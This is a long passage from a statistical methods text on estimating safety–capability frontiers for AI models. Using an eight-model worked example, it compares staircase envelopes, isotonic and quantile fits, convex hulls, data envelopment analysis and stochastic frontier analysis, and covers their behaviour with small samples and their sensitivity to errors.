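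The source of the scatter determines whether averages or extremes are more informative. In *Adaptive Function Estimation in Nonparametric Regression with One-Sided Errors*, Jirak, Meister and Reiss (2014) study data in which every point lies on or below the curve, such as the best annual times over 1,500 metres with their sign reversed. They replace local averages with local extremes, which can approach the curve faster if enough points lie close to it. A safety chart resembles their case when shortfalls are much larger than the noise. If the noise is larger, the highest points are high mostly by luck and averaging is safer, although the average still needs some adjustment to reach the edge.

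### Moving the average curve to the edge

Keshvari and Kuosmanen (2013), in *Stochastic non-convex envelopment of data*, show that the free disposal hull is isotonic regression with the added constraint that no point may lie above the curve. Under that constraint, each fitted value must be at least as high as the model's own score and the score of every more capable model. The lowest such value is the running maximum, which is the staircase envelope.

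They also consider shifting the isotonic curve upward until it covers every point. In the example, G is furthest above the curve, by 5 points, so the shifted values are 101, 96.5, 96.5, 87.5, 87.5, 80, 80 and 67. The first is impossible because it exceeds 100%. Shifting the curve in log-odds avoids this. Raising the fitted value at G from 75% to 80% multiplies the odds of safe behaviour by 4/3, and multiplying the odds by 4/3 everywhere gives 97.0% at A and 68.5% at H.

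Keshvari and Kuosmanen find that, without noise, the shifted curve discriminates between units better than the free disposal hull does. In the example, five models lie on the staircase but only G on the shifted curve. This sharper distinction depends on the strong assumption that the frontier has the same shape as average practice. If developers of highly capable models fall further short of the frontier than others, the average curve drops more steeply than the frontier, and no single shift can make them match.

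For noisy data, they propose setting the size of the shift from the skewness of the residuals, the differences between the scores and the fitted curve. Noise scatters scores evenly in both directions, while large shortfalls pull some scores far down, so a long lower tail indicates how large the shortfalls are. None of the pools here contains more than two of the eight models, so the residuals are 0 for A and H, plus and minus 1.5 for each of the next two pairs, and plus and minus 5 for F and G. Because these residuals are symmetric, the method would estimate the average shortfall as zero and leave the curve where it is. The same would happen with any set of scores in which every pool had at most two models.

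Another approach is to fit an isotonic quantile. Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022), in *Partial frontiers are not quantiles*, choose the monotone curve with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty per unit of distance is τ for a point above the curve and 1 − τ for a point below it. At τ = 0.9, the penalty for leaving G one point above the curve is nine times the penalty for leaving F one point below it, so the step for F and G rises all the way to 80.

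The share of points above the fitted curve can be at most 1 − τ. With eight models, any τ above 7/8 therefore leaves no model above the curve, and the lowest curve that covers them all is the staircase. An isotonic "90% quantile" of eight models thus offers no protection against a lucky score. In this example, the fit is the staircase at every τ above 0.5, because each pool has two models and the fit takes the higher score. At exactly 0.5, any height between 70 and 80 fits F and G equally well. Dai and colleagues describe this non-uniqueness as a drawback of quantile fits.

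Dai and colleagues also test an isotonic expectile, which penalises squared distances instead. Its steps are weighted averages, so at a weight of 0.9 the step for F and G is 79 rather than 80. Their simulations use one input and true outputs ranging from 1 to about 6. With 50 units, the smallest sample, the estimated 90% quantile was too low by 0.28 on average, and the expectile version by 0.39. With 1,000 units, the errors were 0.03 and 0.05. These are errors in estimating the 90% quantile, which is not the frontier.

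### Smoothed envelopes

The staircase drops by 18 points just past model G's capability score, but a real frontier probably has no such sudden drop. In *Data envelope fitting with constrained polynomial splines*, Daouia, Noh and Park replace the steps with a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. They choose the spline with the least area beneath it among those that cover every point and either never rise or never fall. With quadratic pieces, the slope changes linearly between knots, so checking its sign at the knots is enough to ensure that the curve keeps to one direction, and the problem becomes a linear program. Cubic pieces give a smoother curve but need a more complex optimisation.

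The simplest such curve for the eight models has one quadratic piece. It passes through A, C and G, whose scores are 96, 93 and 80. At E's capability the curve is at 87.9, about 4 points above E's score. At H's capability it is at 74.5, more than 12 points above H's score, and H has no influence on the curve.

Fitting a smooth curve reduces the downward error when the true frontier is smooth. Daouia, Noh and Park ran simulations with as few as 25 points, no noise and an S-shaped frontier rising from about 0 to 1. When points were evenly distributed below the frontier, the quadratic spline had a root-mean-square error of about 0.11, against 0.14 for a staircase with its corners joined by straight lines. When points were scarce near the frontier, the errors were about 0.17 and 0.21. But the spline can be too high even without noise, whereas the original staircase cannot. The spline also still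 lies on or above every score, including those raised by luck. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) uses splines of this kind in a model that includes noise, so points can lie above the frontier.

The number of pieces matters a great deal in a small sample because a spline with k pieces of degree p has p + k coefficients. Three cubic pieces would need six coefficients for eight models. Daouia, Noh and Park choose the number of pieces with criteria that penalise extra coefficients, and note that a monotone curve usually needs very few. *npbr*, by Daouia, Laurent and Noh, provides free software for staircase, smoothed and outlier-resistant frontiers. The formulas for these methods generally assume a rising frontier, so an analyst fitting the trade-off frontier should first reverse the sign of the capability scores.

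### When one score is wrong or missing

The table gives the height of each curve at E's capability of 50 after a change to a model other than E. In the last column, G scores 86 instead of 80, about two standard errors too high.

| Curve | All eight models | Without F | Without G | G scores 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 84 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| Isotonic regression | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
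| Isotonic regression, shifted up | 87.5 | 84 | 84 | 90.5 |
| Isotonic 90% quantile | 84 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| One-piece quadratic envelope | 87.9 | 87.9 | 84 | 89.7 |

Removing a dominated model, such as F, doesn't change the staircase. Removing a corner lowers the staircase only between that corner and the next one to its left. Without G, it drops from 80 to 70 between capabilities 50 and 62, and from 80 to 62 between 62 and 66. A score that is too high can affect a wider range. If G scored 86 instead of 80, it would score higher than E and D, raising the staircase by 2 points at each of them and by 6 points at F and G.

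Isotonic regression changes the least of these curves when a score is wrong. Yang and Barber prove that an error in one score cannot move any fitted value by more than the error itself, and their theorem also implies that the total movement across all fitted values cannot exceed the error. The extra 6 points in G's score raise the fitted values for F and G by 3 points each and don't change the others. The same error moves the staircase by a total of 16 points across D, E, F and G.

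Shifting the isotonic curve loses this stability, because the largest residual sets the height of the whole curve. When G scores 86, the shift grows from 5 points to 8, which raises the curve even at A. A dominated model can also raise the curve at A. F's low score pulls down the average for its pool, which leaves G further above the fitted curve and makes the shift larger. Removing F reduces the shift from 5 points to 1.5 and lowers the estimated frontier at A by 3.5 points, although F is far less safe than A.

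The quadratic envelope can even magnify an error. When G scores 86, the curve rises by 9.3 points at H, because it must stay smooth and no other point limits its height there. Removing G lowers the curve by 12.5 points at H but raises it by almost 3 points at A.

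## Convex hulls and data envelopment analysis

Unlike the staircase envelope, the upper convex hull assumes that blends of attainable results are also attainable, so it includes results between those of two existing models. The hull never falls below the staircase. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) scores each model's efficiency by measuring it against the hull.

### Building the hull

From left to right, the slope of an upper hull gets steeper at every corner. An analyst can therefore build the hull by listing the undominated models in order of capability, calculating the slope between neighbours, and dropping any model where the slope becomes shallower. After each removal, the analyst recalculates the slope across the gap and checks the neighbours again.

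| Link | Change in safety | Change in capability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | −3 | 15 | −0.20 |
| C to E | −9 | 15 | −0.60 |
| E to G | −4 | 16 | −0.25 |
| G to H | −18 | 9 | −2.00 |

The slope flattens from −0.60 to −0.25 at E, so E lies below the line from C to G and drops out. That line has a slope of −13/31, or about −0.42. The slopes are now −0.20, −0.42 and −2.00. Each is steeper than the last, so the hull consists of A, C, G and H.

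At E's capability of 50, the hull is at 93 − 15 × 13/31 = 86.7, which is 2.7 points above E's score. E is therefore below the hull, even though no model dominates it. The evidence that E is below the hull is weak, because the errors in C, E and G give the gap a standard error of about 3.1 points. The hull is 4.4 points above B, 9.1 above D and 11.7 above F.

A wrong score at a corner affects the hull on both sides of it. If G scored 86 instead of 80, the hull would rise by 2.9 points at E's capability, while the staircase would rise by 2. The hull would also rise between G and H. Without G, E would return to the hull, and the hull's height at E's capability would fall to 84.

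### Mixing two models

The usual justification for the straight lines is that a developer can mix models. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 16 of every 31 requests to C and the other 15 to G. The average capability score is (16 × 35 + 15 × 66)/31 = 50, and the average safety score is (16 × 93 + 15 × 80)/31 = 86.7. This is the point on the hull directly above E. Splitting the requests in other proportions gives the other points on the line from C to G.

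*ROUTERBENCH* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to routers, which are programs that choose a language model for each request. Its benchmark holds 405,467 results from 11 models on 64 tasks, and it plots the quality of each model's answers against their cost. It then draws a non-decreasing convex hull, which follows the upper hull but stays level wherever spending more would bring no improvement. Quality need not fall as spending rises, because a developer can always waste the extra money, for example by generating an answer several times and keeping only the last one. This is the same free disposal that the staircase assumes.

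Hu and colleagues also used the hull to define a baseline, which they called the Zero router. It picks models at random, regardless of the request, in the proportions that give the best average quality at a given cost. They considered a router worthwhile only if it beat this baseline.

The argument predates language models. Provost and Fawcett applied it to classifiers, such as programs that flag fraudulent accounts, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fraudulent accounts a classifier catches against the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags. To reach a point on the line between two classifiers, they choose one of them at random for each account. The probability of choosing the right-hand classifier is the point's distance from the left-hand one, divided by the length of the line.

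Provost and Fawcett also show that the hull is useful without any mixing. Each corner is the best choice for some range of trade-offs between safety and capability, and the slopes of the hull on either side of the corner set that range. Suppose a developer would give up to w points of safety for one more point of capability. The best model is A if w is below 0.20, C if it is between 0.20 and 0.42, G if it is between 0.42 and 2, and H if it is above 2. E is never the best, because it beats C only if w is above 0.60 and beats G only if w is below 0.25.

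But E can be the best single model for a developer who has a minimum capability requirement instead of a fixed rate for trading safety against capability. If the requirement is 48 and the developer can use only one model, E is the safest choice. Whether E is inefficient therefore depends on whether the developer can mix models.

### When mixing fails for safety

If the evaluator tested both models on the same tasks and the developer assigns requests at random, the mixture's percentage of safe responses is the weighted average of the two models' percentages. Log-odds do not average this way. A hull drawn in log-odds would run straight from A to G and pass through 90.7% at capability 43, but the best mixture at that capability, of C and G, averages only 89.6%.

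Averages are a poor guide when a few failures matter far more than the rest. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) score a deployed system by its usefulness minus its costs, including the expected cost of failures. They set hard limits on harms that nobody can price instead of including them in this sum. Suppose that G gave a catastrophic answer to 10 requests per million and C to none, and that the limit was one per million. A mixture could then send at most a tenth of its requests to G, so its average capability could be at most about 38. If E, at capability 50, met the limit by itself, it would be a better choice than any permitted mixture of C and G, even though it lies below the hull. Provost and Fawcett warn more generally that some constraints exclude points on the hull but allow points below it.

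A limit on what the system could ever do is even stricter, because if G can produce a particular dangerous answer, so can any mixture that includes G, however small G's share.

Attackers who can retry cause another problem. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, and each succeeds independently with a probability equal to the model's failure rate. C stays safe through all ten with probability 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, and G with probability 0.80¹⁰, or 11%. A 16:15 mixture on the line between them would stay safe 30% of the time. But if the system chooses a model afresh for each attempt, the mixture stays safe only 24% of the time, which puts it below the line. Assigning each user permanently to one model would restore the 30%, provided attackers could not open new accounts.

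The damage is greater if an attack always works on G and never on C, because an attacker with five attempts at the mixture would reach G with probability 96%. Retrying also gives users access to G's skills, so a mixture with an average capability of 50 can help a persistent criminal about as much as G can.

A mixture's capability score also has to equal the average of its models' scores, weighted by how often each is used. This holds for a simple mean of benchmark percentages, but not for the index that Ho and colleagues fitted, which relates capability to benchmark scores through an S-shaped curve. Suppose two models have capabilities of 0 and 4 on that index, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The models score 50% and 98.2%, so an even mixture scores 74.1%, which corresponds to a capability of 1.05, not the average of 2. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and the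 same slope, the mixture scores 25.9%, which corresponds to 2.95. No single capability score describes the mixture, so a straight line between the two models on this index does not show what mixing them can achieve.

Even where mixing works, the result describes a system built from several models, so it doesn't show that a developer could train one model with a capability of 50 and a safety score of 86.7. Similarly, in *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) call the expected loss calculated from a classifier's ROC hull an optimistic but unrealistic bound, because it assumes the best possible threshold under all conditions.

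The hull is not an upper limit on what several models can do together, either. A router that reads each request could send suspicious ones to C and ordinary ones to G, and so do better than random mixing. Research on accuracy suggests that such gains are possible but hard to obtain. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets and found that several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores from that benchmark:

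| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random among all models | 48.79 |
| Always the best single model | 68.01 |
| Best router | 71.94 |
| Perfect choice for each question, with hindsight | 91.64 |

The best router gained about 4 points over the best single model, out of a possible gain of 24. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar ceiling when it tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, including the one by Hu and colleagues. These benchmarks do not test routing for safety, which might be easier because the router only has to recognise a dangerous request, not predict which model will answer correctly.

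### DEA as a linear program

DEA measures how far a model is from the hull along a line from the origin. If we treat capability and safety as two outputs and give every model the same input of 1, the program for a model with scores c₀ and S₀ is:

maximise φ, subject to

Σ λⱼcⱼ ≥ φc₀

Σ λⱼSⱼ ≥ φS₀

Σ λⱼ = 1, with every λⱼ ≥ 0

Each λⱼ is the share of requests that a mixture sends to model j. The program finds the largest φ for which some mixture scores at least φ times as high as the evaluated model on both measures. The evaluated model's efficiency is 1/φ.

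For E, the best mixture sends 47.4% of requests to C and 52.6% to G. It scores 51.3 for capability and 86.2 for safety, both 2.6% higher than E's scores. E's efficiency is therefore 1/1.026, or about 0.975. For F, the best mixture sends 80.5% to G and 19.5% to H. It scores 67.8 for capability and 76.5 for safety, both 9.3% higher than F's scores, so F's efficiency is about 0.915.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is Charnes and colleagues' original idea of judging each unit by the weighting that gives it the best result. The weights on capability and safety must be non-negative, and they maximise the model's weighted score subject to no model in the set scoring above 1. With two outputs, only five weightings need checking. Three come from the links of the hull, and the other two put all the weight on either capability or safety.

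| Models that score 1 | Weighted score | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | S/96 | 0.875 | 0.729 |
| A and C | (c + 5S)/500 | 0.940 | 0.824 |
| C and G | (13c + 31S)/3338 | **0.975** | 0.892 |
| G and H | (2c + S)/212 | 0.868 | **0.915** |
| H | c/75 | 0.667 | 0.827 |

The highest number in each column is that model's efficiency. The same method gives B 0.956 and D 0.916, while A, C, G and H score 1.

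A dominated model can still score 1. For example, a model with A's safety score of 96 but a capability of only 15 would also get 1, because the weighting in the first row gives capability zero weight. Such a model is only weakly efficient, and the analyst has to solve a further program to detect its slack, the room for improvement in one score.

### Constant and variable returns to scale

Charnes and colleagues' version of DEA, the CCR model, assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles every output. The BCC model, introduced by Banker, Charnes and Cooper in 1984, allows variable returns to scale by requiring the shares λⱼ to add up to 1. This limits comparisons to mixtures of real units, whereas the CCR model also allows scaled-up or scaled-down copies of them.

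The choice makes no difference to the program above. *Radial Data Envelopment Analysis models without inputs or without outputs* (1999) proves that the two DEA models coincide when there is a single constant input. This is because multiplying an AI model's input and outputs by a factor above one would require more than one unit of input, and multiplying them by a factor below one would only lower its outputs.

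The direction of measurement still matters. An output-oriented program, like the one above, measures how much a unit's outputs could grow with the same inputs, while an input-oriented one measures how much its inputs could shrink with the same outputs. DEAzone's glossary entry *input oriented* notes that the CCR model gives the same efficiencies either way but the BCC model does not. With a constant input, an input-oriented BCC program gives every model a score of 1, because the shares add up to 1 and so every mixture uses one unit of input. An analyst who picked this option in a software package would conclude that all eight models were efficient.

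Returns to scale matter when the input varies. Suppose an analyst treats lost capability, measured as 100 − c, as the input and safety as the only output. Under constant returns, each model's efficiency is its ratio of safety to lost capability, divided by the best ratio in the set. H has the highest ratio, 62/25 = 2.48, so it is the only efficient model. A, the safest model, has a ratio of 96/80 = 1.2 and an efficiency of only 0.48. This result depends on assuming that giving up four times as much capability would quadruple safety, which would take H's 62% far past 100%.

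Assuming variable returns to scale gives a more sensible comparison. An output-oriented BCC program with lost capability as the input compares each model's safety score with the hull's safety score at the same capability. E's efficiency is 84/86.7 = 0.969, D's is 0.899 and F's is 0.857.

### Why moving a zero changes the scores

In the two-output program, DEA's efficiency scores are radial, which means that they measure distance along a line from the origin. They therefore depend on where each scale has its zero. A capability scale often has no natural zero, and an analyst could add 100 to every capability score without changing any gap between models or any corner of the hull. The efficiencies would still change:

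| Model | Efficiency | Efficiency after adding 100 to capability | Points of safety below the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.956 | 0.963 | 4.4 |
| D | 0.916 | 0.939 | 9.1 |
| E | 0.975 | 0.982 | 2.7 |
| F | 0.915 | 0.956 | 11.7 |

D is slightly ahead of F on the original scale. After the change, F is clearly ahead, although the models are the same. On a scale centred on zero, such as the one Ren and colleagues used, some capability scores are negative. Standard DEA does not accept negative data, so the analyst would have to add a constant, and the choice of constant would affect the results.

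The last column avoids the problem because a vertical gap in points of safety does not depend on the zero of either scale, and readers can interpret it directly. The BCC scores with lost capability as the input also stay the same when the capability scale shifts. But near the top of the scale, ratios of safety scores can make differences in failure rate look small. E scores 0.969, yet its failure rate of 16% is about a fifth higher than the 13.3% at the hull.

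### DEA studies of language models

Published applications to language models mostly compare performance with resources rather than safety with capability, but they face the same difficulties. Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis*, studied 14 models, most of them small by current standards. They trained each of the five largest at three learning rates, which gave them 24 units to compare. The inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters. The outputs were speed and the average score on GLUE, a set of language tests.

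Two of the 24 units were efficient under constant returns and four under variable returns. The version of RoBERTa with the highest GLUE score, 0.830, had an efficiency of 0.501 under constant returns and 1 under variable returns. A very simple model with a GLUE score of 0.408 was efficient under both. Another four units had a variable-returns score of 1 but were only weakly efficient. The logarithm also makes the zero point arbitrary again, since counting parameters in thousands would subtract a constant from every value and change the efficiencies.

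*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the environmental footprints of 30 models and calculated efficiencies for 27 of them. The output was an intelligence index, and the five inputs were energy per query, the data centre's energy overhead, two measures of water use and the carbon intensity of its electricity. The paper used cross-efficiency, which scores each model with its own weights and those of all the others, to stop models from benefiting from unusually favourable weights. Claude-3.7 Sonnet came first with 0.886, and DeepSeek-R1 came last with 0.058.

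Four of the five inputs describe the data centre rather than the model, and Jegham and colleagues used the same values for every model on the same host. For DeepSeek, they used averages for Chinese data centres. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.060, second to last, although its estimated energy use was about half of o3's for short queries and less than half for longer ones. o3's higher intelligence may explain part of the difference, but these scores seem to depend heavily on where a model runs.

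Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, applied the CCR model to 318 models, with price as the input and a quality score from 0 to 100 as the output. Only two were efficient, both from the company Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The mean efficiency was 0.087.

With one input and one output, a model's CCR score is its quality per dollar divided by the highest quality per dollar in the set. Input prices ranged from $0.01 to $150, a factor of 15,000, while quality ranged only from 35 to 95, so price almost entirely determined the scores. A model with a quality of 95 at $1 would have less than 3% of the efficiency of one with a quality of 35 at $0.01. Du reports that changing the quality scores by 20% left the ranking the same, but this is weak evidence for the method because quality had so little effect on the scores. Switching to variable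 returns to scale changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.772 between the two rankings. The quality score was a rough composite of benchmark results.

Assuming variable returns to scale tends to rate more methods as efficient than assuming constant returns, especially in a small set. *CP-Agent* (2026) uses the BCC model, which assumes variable returns, to compare a handful of methods for solving programming problems, with cost as the input and the share of problems solved as the output. Three methods built on the DeepSeek model have an efficiency of 1, including the base model on its own. Barring ties, the cheapest method and the most accurate one are always on a variable-returns frontier. Among the eight models, A and H are on the frontier for the same reason.

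### How many models a hull needs

If the true frontier bends outward and the scores have no noise, the hull approaches it faster than the staircase. Either estimate can be t points too low only if a region t points deep, just under the frontier, contains no models. For the staircase, this region is a triangle with an area proportional to t². For the hull, it is a thin slice between a smooth curve and a straight line, with a width proportional to √t and therefore an area proportional to t × √t = t^(3/2). With n models, the largest region likely to be empty has an area proportional to 1/n, so the hull's typical error is proportional to n^(−2/3).

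Park, Jeong and Simar (2010) show in *Asymptotic Distribution of Conical-Hull Estimators of Directional Edges* that, with p inputs and q outputs, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/(p+q+1)) under variable returns and n^(−2/(p+q)) under constant returns. With lost capability as the only input and safety as the only output, p = q = 1, so the rate under variable returns is n^(−2/3). At that rate, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many models, or 23 instead of 8. The staircase would need 32 at its best rate.

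These results require a smooth frontier, plenty of models close to it, and a convex set of attainable results. When the set is convex and there is no noise, the hull is never too high. Mixing makes the set convex for systems that combine several models, as long as only averages matter. For single models, the true frontier might bend inward between C and G. The hull would then be too high there, and adding more models would not correct it.

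DEA users often rely on rules of thumb for sample size. Zhou and colleagues follow one that requires at least twice as many units as inputs and outputs combined. DEAzone quotes another, from Banker and colleagues in 1989, that requires at least max(p × q, 3(p + q)) units for p inputs and q outputs. With one constant input and two outputs, the eight models satisfy the first rule, which requires six units, but not the second, which requires nine. If the analyst instead treats lost capability as the input and safety as the output, the second rule requires only six units and the models satisfy it, although the hull is the same.

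The rules for how many units DEA needs, given the number of inputs and outputs, have little theory behind them, and few researchers seem to apply them explicitly. Jaafaripooyan, Emamgholipour and Raei reviewed 122 efficiency studies of Iranian health care and found only six that explicitly used such a rule. Cook, Tone and Zhu (2014), in *Data envelopment analysis*, say that people in the field often hold incorrect views about the number of inputs and outputs relative to the number of units. The rules are meant to stop DEA from rating nearly every unit as efficient, but they don't ensure that the estimated frontier is close to the true one.

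DEA can rate too many models as efficient, because each added score gives models another way to reach an efficiency of 1. A model with the best result on any one score is efficient even if it is the worst on all the others, since DEA can put all the weight on that score. If F had the best result on a test of resistance to hidden instructions, adding that test as a third output would raise its efficiency from 0.915 to 1. With eight scores, each of the eight models could be the best on a different score, and all eight would then be rated efficient.

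Dominance weakens in the same way. If eight models had independent scores, an average of 2.7 would be undominated with two scores, 4.5 with three, 5.8 with four and 6.7 with five. DEA would exclude a few of these, as it excludes E, but the pattern would be similar. With more scores, the error also shrinks more slowly as models are added. With one input and three outputs under variable returns, the rate is n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes nearly six times as many models.

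*A Unified Maximum-Margin Framework for Data Envelopment Analysis* (Akahoshi, Ueda and Kitahara, 2026) addresses this by leaving each unit out of the set it is compared with, while still capping its score at 1. Such methods can separate units that ordinary DEA ties, but they add no information about where the frontier is. With only eight models and several safety tests, it is better to average the tests into one score first or draw a separate hull for each test.

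## Stochastic frontier analysis with few models

Unlike the staircase and the hull, stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) allows a model to score above the frontier through luck. It fits a curve through the scores and uses the pattern of the scatter to estimate how far above that curve the frontier lies. Eight points give very little information about that pattern, and on the eight-model example the standard method estimates a shortfall of zero for every model.

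### The model and its likelihood

Aigner and colleagues, like Meeusen and van den Broeck, start from the split into noise and shortfall:

Sᵢ = f(cᵢ) + vᵢ − uᵢ

Analysts then assume a distribution for each error. The noise v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σᵥ. The shortfall u is usually half-normal, meaning it is distributed like the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ, so small shortfalls are the most common. The average shortfall is 0.80σᵤ and its variance is 0.36σᵤ². The simplest choice for the frontier f is a straight line, a + bc.

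Let εᵢ = Sᵢ − f(cᵢ), which is the combined error vᵢ − uᵢ. Its probability density is

p(ε) = (2/σ) φ(ε/σ) Φ(−λε/σ), with σ² = σᵤ² + σᵥ² and λ = σᵤ/σᵥ

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The factor Φ(−λε/σ) is close to 1 well below the frontier and close to 0 well above it, so it removes most of the upper half of the bell curve. When λ is zero, the factor is ½ everywhere and an ordinary normal distribution remains. The log-likelihood of a set of scores is the sum of ln p(εᵢ), and a computer searches for the values of a, b, σ and λ that maximise it. With eight models, that means estimating four unknowns from eight scores.

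The fitted model also gives an estimate of each unit's shortfall, using the formula of Jondrow and colleagues. Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, set it out as follows. Given ε, the shortfall has a normal distribution cut off at zero, with

μ* = −εσᵤ²/σ² and σ*² = σᵤ²σᵥ²/σ²

and its expected value is

E(u | ε) = μ* + σ* φ(μ*/σ*)/Φ(μ*/σ*)

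For a score far below the frontier, the last term is negligible, and the formula attributes a fraction σᵤ²/σ² of the gap to shortfall and the rest to bad luck. For a score above the frontier, μ* is negative, but the estimated shortfall is still slightly positive because a lucky model may also have some shortfall.

### Why everything depends on the lean of the residuals

Shortfall has three effects on the scores, but only one distinguishes it from noise. The other two are a lower average and a wider scatter. A lower frontier would also reduce the average, so, as Aigner and colleagues note, ordinary least squares estimates the slope correctly and gets only the height wrong. The scatter could also be wider because there is more noise. The total variance is σᵥ² + 0.36σᵤ², and many combinations of σᵥ and σᵤ give the same total.

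Shortfall's remaining effect is to make the residuals asymmetric by giving them a long lower tail, which noise does not do. The third moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean) measures this asymmetry. Under the half-normal assumption, the third moment of ε is −0.218σᵤ³.

For the eight models, the least-squares line is S = 107.6 − 0.542c. These are the residuals:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
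|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (points) | −0.8 | −2.4 | 4.4 | −3.8 | 3.5 | −4.0 | 8.2 | −5.0 |

The longer tail points upwards, towards G. The third moment is about +51, and dividing it by the cube of the standard deviation gives a skewness of +0.57. No value of σᵤ can produce a positive third moment in this model. Maximum likelihood therefore sets σᵤ to zero and returns the ordinary regression line as the frontier, with C, E and G above it. Economists call this the wrong skewness problem.

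Donald Waldman explained the result in 1982. *Stationary Points for Parametric Stochastic Frontier Models* (Horrace and Wright, 2016) summarises his finding that the least-squares line with zero shortfall is always a stationary point of the likelihood, where small changes in the parameters do not change the likelihood to first order. If the residuals are skewed upwards, this point is also a local maximum.

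An approximation shows why. Suppose the fitted model keeps the mean and variance of the residuals but has skewness γ, while the residuals themselves have skewness g. For small values of γ, the log-likelihood of n scores changes by roughly

n(gγ/6 − γ²/12)

compared with a model that has no skewness. Shortfall can only make γ negative. If g is positive, both terms then reduce the likelihood, and the best available choice is γ = 0.

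The same formula shows that eight residuals can provide little evidence of shortfall. If the skewness had been −0.57 instead of +0.57, including shortfall would have raised the best fit's log-likelihood by about 0.22, making the scores only about 1.25 times as probable as without it. Even pure half-normal shortfall with no noise has a skewness of only −1.0, and the standard error of skewness for eight normal observations is about 0.6.

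The residuals still lean upwards, the wrong direction, if the analyst removes G and fits the line again. If the analyst instead converts the safety scores from percentages to log-odds before fitting, the skewness becomes −0.06, which is slightly in the expected direction. Matching the third moment then gives a shortfall of about two points at E's capability, whereas SFA on the percentages gives none.

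### How often real shortfall goes undetected

Simar and Wilson simulated samples in which shortfall was present and the SFA model was exactly right, then counted how many were skewed in the wrong direction. They drew 1,000 samples for each combination of sample size and variance ratio σᵤ²/σᵥ².

| Sample size | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46.4% | 39.0% | 32.0% | 11.4% |
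| 50 | 45.5% | 38.1% | 21.9% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 40.5% | 30.1% | 14.2% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |

With no shortfall, the figure would be 50%. These simulations drew their errors directly from the assumed distribution, and their smallest samples are three times the size of the eight-model example. Having to fit a line to eight points hides some of the skew in the errors, so the failure rates for eight models should be higher than those in the top row.

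Even when a sample's residuals are skewed in the expected direction, the estimates are still poor. In simulations with 50 observations, Aigner and colleagues found that estimates of σᵤ² tended to be too low when the model also estimated an intercept. Doubling the sample to 100 made no perceptible difference.

Wrong skewness is common in real data but rare in published work. *The wrong skewness problem in stochastic frontier analysis* (Papadopoulos and Parmeter, 2023) cites a 1992 book on industrial efficiency in which 27% of 1,318 industry samples had the wrong skewness. A later survey of 117 published farming studies found no cases. Papadopoulos and Parmeter conclude that researchers had been abandoning samples with the wrong skewness. An evaluator who tries several capability indexes and safety tests but reports only the combination for which SFA finds a shortfall would be making the same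 mistake.

The usual confidence intervals do not reveal the problem. When σᵤ is zero, they shrink to a single value, which implies that every unit is certainly on the frontier. In Simar and Wilson's simulations with 100 firms and a variance ratio of 1, 95% confidence intervals for average efficiency contained the true value only 65% of the time.

Simar and Wilson propose a parametric bootstrap instead. The analyst fits the model, simulates many new data sets from the fitted values, refits the model to each, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. If the original estimate is zero, roughly half of the simulated data sets will skew downwards by chance and give a positive shortfall, so the interval extends upwards from zero. In the same simulations, these intervals contained the true average 97% of the time. But the method relies entirely on the assumed error distributions, and Simar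 and Wilson tested it only with samples of 100 and 1,000.

### Bad luck or a real pattern?

Simar and Wilson argue that wrong skewness is not evidence against the model, because a correct model often produces it. Changing the model in response would also undermine any later statistical test, which assumes the analyst chose the model before seeing the results. Papadopoulos and Parmeter disagree, pointing out that shortfall makes the residuals lean downwards only if small shortfalls are the most common. If most firms are very inefficient and a few are nearly efficient, the residuals lean upwards even though shortfalls are large.

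That pattern is plausible for AI models. If most developers put little effort into preventing a particular unsafe behaviour and one puts in a lot, most models will lie well below the frontier and one will lie far above the rest, as G does. Standard SFA would then estimate no shortfall even though the typical shortfall was large.

Papadopoulos and Parmeter also argue that if the wrong sign has a 20% chance of arising by luck, there is an 80% chance that the sample's sign is right. This does not follow, because the 20% is the chance of an upward lean when the standard model is true. The chance that an observed upward lean is misleading also depends on how plausible the alternatives were beforehand.

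In their simulations, among samples of 25 with the wrong skewness and a variance ratio of 1, the noise was positively skewed by chance in 74%. An AI evaluator can check for this by running the test again. If G scored about 80 on a fresh set of runs, luck would be an unlikely explanation for its position. If it fell to 74, G would no longer be the model furthest above the line, but the residuals would still be positively skewed, at about +0.44.

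### Moving the line up

The simplest remedy keeps the slope from least squares and moves the line up until no model lies above it. In the example, the line moves up 8.2 points, which is G's residual. This method is called corrected least squares, but Papadopoulos and Parmeter use that name for a shift equal to the average shortfall implied by the third moment, which Simar and Wilson call modified least squares. The third-moment version is impossible here because it would require a negative σᵤ.

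Shifting the line by the largest residual always gives an answer, but it assumes there is no noise. It counts all of G's 8.2 points as skill, although the standard error of G's score is 2.8. The frontier also reaches 104.9% at A's capability, which is impossible.

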